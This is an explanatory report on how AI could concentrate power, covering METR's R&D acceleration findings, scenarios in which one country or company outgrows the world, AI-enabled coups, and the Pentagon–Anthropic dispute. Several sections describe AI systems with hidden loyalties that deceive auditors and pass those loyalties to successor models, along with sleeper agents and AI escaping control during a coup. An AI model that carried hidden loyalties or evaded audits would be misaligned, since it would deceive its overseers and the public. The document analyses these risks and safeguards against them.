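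METR found that Anthropic's scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said Anthropic made as much progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

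*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. That figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than others do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

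METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times what it was, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72. But AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life". The finding also covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

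Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. It said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement on a question that could affect everyone.

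At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month lead is worth about 6.7 points instead of 3.5, a real advantage but far less than the 35 points in the example. This assumes that Anthropic's rivals are not speeding up, but *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that AI had made research engineers about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Earlier signs of acceleration had possible causes other than AI doing the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new kind of model can raise scores even if AI did none of the research. A single release can also mislead. Anthropic's Mythos Preview seemed to break the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, but a reader of *Over eight months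 of progress in two*, an analysis of that jump, pointed out that the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the trend.

Faster coding is even weaker evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this means a researcher's output has more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even a correct estimate of researchers' output would not show how fast AI is progressing, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas.

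In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is getting harder to measure how much public models can contribute to AI research. If this continues, rivals and governments may not notice that a company has pulled far ahead until long afterward.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, but it added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks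 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, on 10 November, it announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had done so. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner sees no contradiction, because one statement covers a single model and the other covers where the company expects its research to go.

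The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, made while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself. Mowshowitz also says Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Those rivals presumably face the same pressure, so several companies are more likely to speed up together.

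### Chips, ideas and close rivals

A shortage of compute could stop a twofold speed-up from becoming tenfold. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of progress R depends equally on research labour L and compute C:

R = √(L × C)

With the same number of chips, a developer would need a hundred times as much research labour to progress ten times as fast. AI could supply that labour, but it would run on chips the developer also needs for experiments. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, even a hundredfold increase would give less than a tenfold speed-up.

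Anthropic wants more chips badly enough to lose money renting them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third because it rented compute at short notice. It has committed to $895 billion of compute. METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is consistent with Anthropic's spending, because a company with enough money can keep buying compute during a shortage. But a leader that rents its chips still depends on suppliers that compete with it.

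Ideas may also spread too slowly to help the follower. Followers have matched older models cheaply by copying methods, but if learning and copying a method takes six months, the leader gains 7 points in that time at the old pace and 70 at ten times that pace. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it thinks its rivals could still learn from it and that it is trying to slow them down.

The leading models are still close, and the top position changed several times in the autumn of 2026. There are also signs that OpenAI's engineers have sped up too. Both make an explosion at only one company less likely than a race in which several accelerate within months of one another. In such a race, how long the follower lags behind and how fast progress becomes matter more than who is ahead today. The comparison of models is incomplete, however, because outsiders can compare only the ones they can use.

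### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use some models internally before selling them, or without ever selling them. Most outsiders have no access to these models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did give outside evaluators access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents used inside the companies.

A company's lead in the models it sells is self-limiting, because anyone can buy access to them. Rivals can study the models' answers and train their own models on them, and governments can use the models to defend themselves. A model kept internal benefits only the company that built it, including by helping to build the next model. Suppose a company sells each model three months after its staff start using it. At today's rate of progress, the model customers use would be 3.5 points behind the one staff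 use. If progress were ten times faster, it would be 35 points behind. Two companies could then sell equally good products while one used a far better model internally.

Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with sole use of a vast workforce of superintelligent AI could develop weapons that threatened even the US military, so she would require companies to sell any model they use internally. Companies already have a commercial reason to do this, since a developer that holds back its best model gives up revenue and may lose customers. But it could keep selling older models, and a few months of sole use might be enough to develop such weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, so it could afford to delay selling its best model.

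### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might also gain lasting dominance without attacking anyone, by growing faster than everyone else. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. He asks whether faster growth could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination.

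The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so its output is to everyone else's as 1 to 3. To reach 90% of the total, it would have to raise that ratio to 9 to 1, a 27-fold increase. If a country grows 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The time required is

ln 27 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 14 years

By then the leader's economy would be about 40 times its original size. Other countries would be 50% richer than before, but together they would produce only a tenth of the world's output.

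The result depends heavily on how much of the leader's growth the others share.

| Growth elsewhere | Years until the leader has half of world output | Years until it has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 15% | 9 | 27 |
| 25% | 28 | 84 |
| 30% | never | never |

If all countries grow at the same constant rate, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times as large, however high the rate. Davidson argues that AGI could change this by making growth accelerate. Today a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and those workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. An economy would therefore grow faster as it got larger.

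His simplest model describes this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is initial output and k sets the speed. It follows that the growth rate is k times current output. Suppose one country starts with output of 2 and another with 1, and k is 0.03. They begin by growing at 6% and 3% a year. The larger economy is twice the size of the smaller at the start, 3.5 times after ten years and 11 times after fifteen. Shortly before year 17 the formula gives it infinite output, so the equation can describe only a phase of growth and not its end. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much at all.

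### What would hold a country back

If larger economies grow faster, the countries outside the United States, which produce 75% of world output, could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away alone. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

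No country is self-sufficient, either. Advanced chips need machines and materials from many countries, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows about lithography before it could make them alone. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that doubled its output every year would recover in about 19 months, so a determined leader might accept the loss. The leader might instead separate its economy gradually, or threaten to separate to get better terms.

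Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, a graph showing how its performance rose with computing power alone made similar systems much easier to build. Other countries can take apart any chip or robot they manage to buy.

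Other countries also have most of the factories and workers that AI would need. Davidson gives the example of American AI teaching German workers to build better robots in German factories. Those robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more. American companies would compete to make such deals, so to prevent them, Washington would have to stop its own firms from earning money abroad. Davidson thinks that would require a very large effort, perhaps by a group that had seized power, or by a bloc of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian states.

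A reader's reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong challenges this, arguing that once AI does all the research, leaks will stop because no human employee will know the secrets and spies will have nobody to recruit. The reply concludes that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless others attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The argument is stronger for research methods than for machines. A country can keep an algorithm in a guarded data centre, but it cannot hide a robot's design for long if it sells the robot around the world.

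Limited access to natural resources could also slow the leader. An economy 40 times its present size would need far more energy and metal, and other countries own much of the supply. Growth would also slow as technology approached its physical limits, which would let others catch up. Davidson sees space as a way around both problems, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the solar system during a temporary lead could make that lead permanent. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the solar system's resources.

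Davidson deliberately leaves out a military response, which may be the most serious obstacle to dominance. Even at 30% growth, the leader in the example needs five years to reach half of world output and another nine to reach 90%. Rivals would see this coming and could cut off supplies, sabotage data centres or threaten war. A country with nuclear weapons does not need a large economy to make such a threat credible. Much faster growth would give rivals less time to act but more reason to act early.

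### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he calls the idea "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might gain through an intelligence explosion and protect by buying most of the world's compute. It would then control nearly all useful cognitive work, but almost none of the machines, buildings and vehicles that production also requires. These are worth about $400 trillion worldwide, so the company could not simply buy a majority.

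To turn a small lead into lasting dominance, a company would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of them and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson estimates that such machines would take about a year to double after AGI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, and its monopoly on the best AI would probably have ended long before then. He later added that doubling could be faster if an intelligence explosion came first. A company is easier to coordinate than a country and could more easily keep its technology to itself, but it has no army. Its government would have strong reasons to step in before the company acquired enough industry to build one.

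## How a government or a single leader could gain control through AI, and what would limit it

A government, unlike a company, already has an army. But soldiers can refuse orders, and so can the police officers, tax collectors and clerks who do a ruler's everyday work. A leader who loses the cooperation of enough of these people loses power, whatever the constitution allows. AI that could do their jobs would remove this limit.

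### Why rulers have needed people who can refuse

An illegal order is harder to carry out when it needs many people. Suppose that a plot needs the cooperation of 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 cooperate is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

If the plot needs only five people, the chance is 95%. Real soldiers and officials don't decide independently. They watch one another, and many join whichever side they expect to win, so a coup can succeed even when most of the army would rather stay out. But a plot that needs hundreds of people is still much harder to start and keep secret.

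Dictators have usually chosen subordinates for loyalty rather than ability, because a capable general is also the person best placed to overthrow them. As a result, the state is badly run. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, argues that AI seems to let rulers avoid this tradeoff by watching subordinates more closely or replacing them.

China has tried to monitor its officials more closely with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to drop it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, who evidently still had enough power to protect themselves.

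Replacing workers with AI would take away their power to resist. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that such presenters need no salary and won't get arrested. They also won't protest as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a news broadcast with an anti-war sign soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

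In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. They argue that competition alone would push institutions to replace people, even if nobody planned it. Their argument includes rulers' need for taxes and labour, whereas the success of a coup depends mainly on who will carry out the orders.

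### How AI could make a coup easier

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three risk factors that would appear once AI surpassed the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of projects that build frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Established democracies would be at risk too.

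AI could be openly loyal to one office-holder. A head of state might press for military robots to put the leader's commands first, despite legal limits on those commands. Armies are cautious about new weapons, but fear of a rival could make them hurry. In civilian systems, AI loyal to one leader could carry out surveillance and censorship that human officials might resist. After a coup, strikes would have little effect if AI could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could even replace the people who had helped with the coup.

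AI could also appear to serve the law and the public while being secretly loyal to someone else. A whole workforce of AI systems can share the same hidden loyalty if they all derive from a few compromised ones. Once AI does most of the work of building new AI, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to its successors, including some that an army later buys. Davidson and colleagues consider company leaders the greatest risk, above all those who have already replaced the employees who might have noticed the secret loyalty.

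Researchers have built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide a goal until they can act on it, so the idea of secret loyalties in AI has some experimental support. But hiding a behaviour in a laboratory model is much easier than creating a loyalty that survives several generations of models and the tests an army would run before relying on them.

Exclusive access to the strongest AI would increase both dangers. A few executives or officials might reserve the best systems for themselves, citing security or productivity, particularly if one company had a large lead. They would then have better strategic advice, faster weapons research and stronger cyber capabilities than anyone trying to stop them. They might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

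Davidson and colleagues illustrate the combination with a story set in 2030 in which the US government puts all frontier AI development under one director. He replaces the researchers with AI that obeys only him, then has it build a secret loyalty to him into every later system. Outside testers miss this because their own AI is far less capable. The army buys the systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director takes over. The plot would have been much harder if human researchers had still worked on the project or if the testers had used equally capable AI.

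### Why a ruler might still depend on people

Gunitsky doubts that automation would free a dictator from unreliable subordinates. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and a ruler cannot judge such technical work. The engineers could influence which warnings reach the ruler and whom the police arrest. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guards, who eventually auctioned off the throne.

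Russia already makes concessions to keep its computer specialists. When they began to leave in 2022, the government gave them deferments from conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. Few of them will ever run a critical AI system, but the government cannot know in advance which ones it will need.

Most autocracies also have to rent advanced AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the large data centre central to the Emirates' plans, which gives the US government some control over it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

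These are real obstacles for a small autocracy, but less so for the rulers of the United States or China, where companies build leading models. A ruler's dependence on a handful of engineers also protects the public less than dependence on a large army of reluctant conscripts. A ruler can afford to make a few engineers very rich, and engineers who removed a ruler might just install another, as the Roman guards did with emperors. If AI systems could maintain themselves, rulers wouldn't need even the engineers. Gunitsky doesn't expect that in the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks it will happen soon.

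AI can help a ruler's opponents too. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes it as a tool of repression that also helps activists organise and expose corruption. Exposing corruption works best when the ruler still depends on other people's support.

### A president's control over the executive branch

A leader could also gain a great deal of power without a coup. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, once a junior lawyer in the US Department of Justice, says the federal bureaucracy is very hard to govern. Civil servants have wide freedom, mainly because no president can supervise millions of employees. He argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI is about to remove this practical limit.

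Rozenshtein uses "unitary executive" to mean a presidency with complete, central control over decisions in the executive branch. At present a president's policy passes through many layers of officials, who interpret it, delay it or quietly ignore it. If agencies used AI to make or prepare their decisions, a president could build his preferences into the software, and a new instruction could apply to every case at once.

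Rozenshtein describes four other changes that would widen what presidents can do with that control:

- **Emergencies could become permanent.** Courts usually defer to presidents in a crisis, and what limited these powers was that crises ended. More than 40 national emergencies are already in force, and constant AI-assisted attacks could justify keeping emergency surveillance running.
- **The government could enforce every law against everyone.** Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would pursue only serious cases. If AI detected every violation, the same laws would punish far more people than Congress intended.
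- **A president could flood public debate.** The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and AI makes it cheap to send each citizen a different message.
- **Military decisions could escape oversight.** Few people can explain why an AI system reached a decision, and official secrecy keeps outsiders from examining it. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box".

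None of this requires AGI. In an interview with Executive Functions, Rozenshtein said his claim is about the AI of the next three to five years. Agencies are adopting AI quickly. The federal inventory listed 3,611 uses in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. But thousands of separate systems across agencies could be as hard to direct as the staff they replace. They would give a president central control only if someone made them all follow the same instructions.

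Perfect enforcement would also require more than better detection. AI might identify every person who overstays a visa, but the government would still need judges, hearings and places to hold people. It could automate some of this, but not as easily as it can search a database.

In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, and he complied. The lecture's claim that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional", quoted in a response by DiNapoli (2026), is therefore too sweeping. Still, a court ruling takes effect because officials obey it, so the constitutional limit depends partly on the practical one.

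Central control also has a democratic defence, because voters elect the president, not the civil servants who delay the president's policies. In LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter accept that automation might make government more efficient and more responsive to voters. But they worry that control of data centres and models is easier to centralise than control of human skill, which is spread across millions of people. Institutions that already command large organisations, such as the executive branch, would therefore gain most.

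### How likely extreme concentration is

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance of both would multiply the two figures and get about 14%.

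Most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, which gives the lead to a ruler who already faces few checks at home. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. The company would supply the AI, and the head of government would supply legal authority and an army. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because such a leader would first have to overcome a government that could notice the danger and step in.

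These numbers mix the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a problem into steps can expose mistakes, but the result still depends on guesses. Suppose a route requires four things to happen, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The route then has a 24% chance, compared with 13% if each step has a 60% chance and 41% if each has an 80% chance. Few people can tell whether such an event is 60% or 80% likely, and nonplus gives wide ranges.

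Saeri and colleagues' expert panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from centralised power at 18%, but this does not support the 23% figure, because the panel counted much milder outcomes and looked only as far as 2030. The ranking of routes is more useful than the total because it rests partly on a reason that people can examine. That reason depends on the government noticing in time, so it would be weaker if a company kept its best models internal, or if the government itself used the company's products and they had secret loyalties.

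The assumption about alignment also hides a dispute over whether preventing human takeover or AI takeover matters more. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that if rule by a few people is only a tenth as bad as AI escaping human control, and would prevent it, a human takeover might be the better outcome. Another commenter replied that a coup attempt would give misaligned AI an unusually good opportunity to escape control, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them. They could hardly ask people to supervise it, since most people would oppose the plot. On that view, much of the work against coups also guards against AI that nobody controls. Davidson and colleagues point out that audits, monitoring and strong computer security help with both.

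### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit what the US government could do with its AI, and the government retaliated. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

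In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. President Trump and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department nevertheless wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months.

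Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In August she ruled that the designation before her was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin described the government's evidentiary record as "slim."

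The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

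The early rulings had left Anthropic unable to win Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. MeriTalk reported in April that defence contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

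The government's supporters see the company as the one seizing power. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals court. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company can decline the government's business, but should not build itself into military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The security concern also has some basis, because a supplier that can alter a model could give it a secret loyalty. But this risk applies to every AI supplier, and the department singled out the one that had just refused its terms.

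However, Anthropic's veto was weak, because the company could withhold its own models but could not stop the department from buying others for the same purposes. The government had much more power over Anthropic, which told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Other suppliers presumably noticed that risk. A law against mass surveillance would bind the department whichever model it bought, and no company would have to risk its business to enforce it.

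### Published rules and AI that obeys the law

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking over. They think safeguards would still help, because some leaders will try to take over only if they see a clear opportunity, and because some safeguards take more than one person to remove.

Governments and companies could publish rules for the legitimate use of AI. A government might ban partisan uses, for example, or forbid any one person from commanding enough military AI for a coup. Publishing the rules helps outsiders notice when they change. But a president can withdraw rules issued by executive order in a day, whereas repealing a statute takes a vote in the legislature. Rules for military systems may also be secret, in which case few people would know if they changed.

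Companies can rewrite their own rules even more easily. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to guide its models' behaviour, asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons that such attempts have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could act as a similar check by refusing. However, the document covers only Anthropic's general-access models, not some specialised ones, and Anthropic decides what the next version will contain.

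Developers could go further and train AI to obey the law even when its owner or commander orders otherwise. Like a soldier, such an AI could refuse an illegal order, but it would lack a soldier's ability to refuse a lawful order that is wrong. This training would do little to address Rozenshtein's concerns, since he argues that existing law permits most of what he describes. A leader with a loyal legislature could also change the law first.

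Cases where the law is disputed are even harder, because an AI system might have minutes to decide whether an order is legal. Two federal courts spent months on the Pentagon dispute and disagreed. If the system followed the government's own lawyers, the executive would be judging itself. If it waited for a court, it might be useless in a real emergency. As a compromise, the system could refuse only clearly illegal orders and send doubtful ones to several officials who do not answer to the same person.

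Whoever can retrain a system can remove its respect for the law. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which do not refuse requests, for purposes such as testing. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* asked why these versions should exist. Someone replied, suggesting that companies could make them only for particular tests and delete them afterwards. Making retraining impossible would be safer still, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting the system, and another reader feared that permanence. Requiring several independent people to approve any change would avoid both extremes, as long as one leader could not appoint them all.

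### Audits and several suppliers

Independent auditors could test models for secret loyalties before an army or ministry used them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to have a hidden objective. Three teams found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data.

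Auditors need information that the developer controls. METR's study of Anthropic relied on the company's cooperation, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before publication. A developer could refuse access unless the law required it, and a government could classify the results or choose friendly auditors. Audits would also become less reliable if the developer's AI were much better than the auditors', as in Davidson and colleagues' story.

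A government could buy critical systems from several suppliers, so that a single hidden loyalty would not affect them all. How much this helps depends on what share of the systems a plotter would need. The table assumes each supplier's system has a 10% chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter, independently of the others.

| Suppliers | At least one compromised | More than half compromised | All compromised |
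|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |

Going from one supplier of the army's AI to five cuts the risk of a coup from 10% to under 1% if a coup requires more than half of that AI, but raises it if a fifth is enough. Several suppliers therefore work best when each system can block the others, for instance when an important order needs approval from two of them. The suppliers may not be independent, though, because they may train on one another's models, rent from the same cloud company or obey the same government order.

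Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to drop one that objects. The Pentagon could remove Claude partly because other companies sell comparable models. Purchasing officials could also stop using several suppliers by not renewing contracts, unless the legislature made funding conditional on a minimum number of suppliers.

### Courts, legislatures and company boards

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a podcast interview that she wants more than one branch of government to have the best AI. A legislature with AI as good as the president's could examine budgets, contracts and surveillance programmes that its staff could never read in full. Courts could handle disputes over automated decisions faster.

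Good AI is of little use without information, though, and the executive decides what to classify. The executive can also affect the supply of models, as the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 showed. A legislature that rented AI from the president's supplier might lose access, or the executive might see its questions. It could protect itself by paying for its own computers and keeping its own copy of a model, and only its members could then vote to stop the funding. Courts have less protection because they depend on the legislature for money and on officials to carry out their rulings.

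A company's board can dismiss a chief executive who misuses AI. Some developers have given this power to people meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. Anthropic set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the right to choose a majority of the directors over time. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

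OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back and replace most of the board. The staff decided the outcome because the company could not function without them. If AI did their work, neither side could appeal to the staff, and the outcome might depend on whether the AI systems followed the board's instructions or the chief executive's.

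## Why people's economic position limits rulers, and whether it would after automation

Citizens sometimes have leverage over a government because it needs their work, as OpenAI's staff had over its board in 2023. In August 1980, strikes in Poland's shipyards forced the communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity. Sixteen months later the army imposed martial law and arrested the union's leaders. But soldiers could not run the economy, and after new strikes in 1988 the government agreed to talks that led to partly free elections.

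Cases like this support the claim that broad economic opportunity is a safeguard against concentrated power, but not a reliable one. China's growth gave hundreds of millions of people better jobs without giving them much say in government. People in a good economic position are able to resist their rulers but aren't always willing to, and AGI could take away that ability.

### What people have, and what they can do with it

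Economic opportunity can mean access to AI tools, access to paid work, ownership of capital such as shares and land, or a guaranteed income from the state. A person can have one of these without another. For example, a translator may have access to an excellent AI model but no paid work, because former customers use the same model to translate for themselves.

People's economic position might restrain a ruler in several ways. People can withhold their labour. The state may need their taxes, which gives it a reason to keep them productive. They can pay for opposition parties, newspapers and lawsuits. They can refuse an illegal order or a bribe if losing their job would not ruin them. Most people currently depend on paid work for all of this. The table shows what would remain if AI and robots could do nearly every job more cheaply than a person.

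| What people have | Withholding labour | State needs their taxes | Funding opposition | Refusing orders or bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | No | Only if they can sell what they make | Makes campaigning cheaper | No |
| Paid work | Only in jobs reserved for people | A little | As far as their pay allows | As far as their savings allow |
| Capital | No | Yes, unless the state seizes it | Yes, unless the state seizes it | Yes, unless the state seizes it |
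| Guaranteed income | No | No | Small sums, if payment is secure | Yes, if payment is secure |

Capital does best in the table, but its owners need protection from the ruler they are supposed to restrain. In 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, who had been funding opposition parties. The state later took over most of his oil company, Yukos. Skills are harder for a government to seize, because skilled people tend to work badly or leave when threatened. Capital would be safer if millions of voters owned it, because seizing it would then anger most of the electorate, but that protection depends on elections.

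A guaranteed income has a similar weakness, because a state that paid everyone's income could cut off any opponent's money. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to make banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protesting lorry drivers. People who relied on the state for income might also censor themselves without any threat. Bryn Rosenfeld's *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020) found that middle-class people in former Soviet countries supported democracy less if they worked for the state than if they had private jobs.

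The ability to refuse orders would also matter less if loyal AI replaced the soldiers and officials who now receive them. It would still matter for judges, election officials and legislators, and for voters whom a candidate might try to bribe.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways that people keep large institutions serving their interests. People can act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also influence institutions because they are needed as workers and consumers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and by Kulveit and colleagues' measure, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Thousands of strangers cooperate to supply a cup of coffee because the buyer can pay for it with money earned by doing something useful for others.

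Governments built schools partly to get productive workers and capable soldiers, and they extended political rights partly to keep people willing to work and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think investment in schools helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later, although authoritarian governments had made that investment for their own reasons.

These reasons could start to weaken before AI can do people's jobs. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer train for it and firms stop teaching it. The resulting shortage of trained workers makes firms need AI sooner. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome in which people remain comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy, and a severe one in which they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

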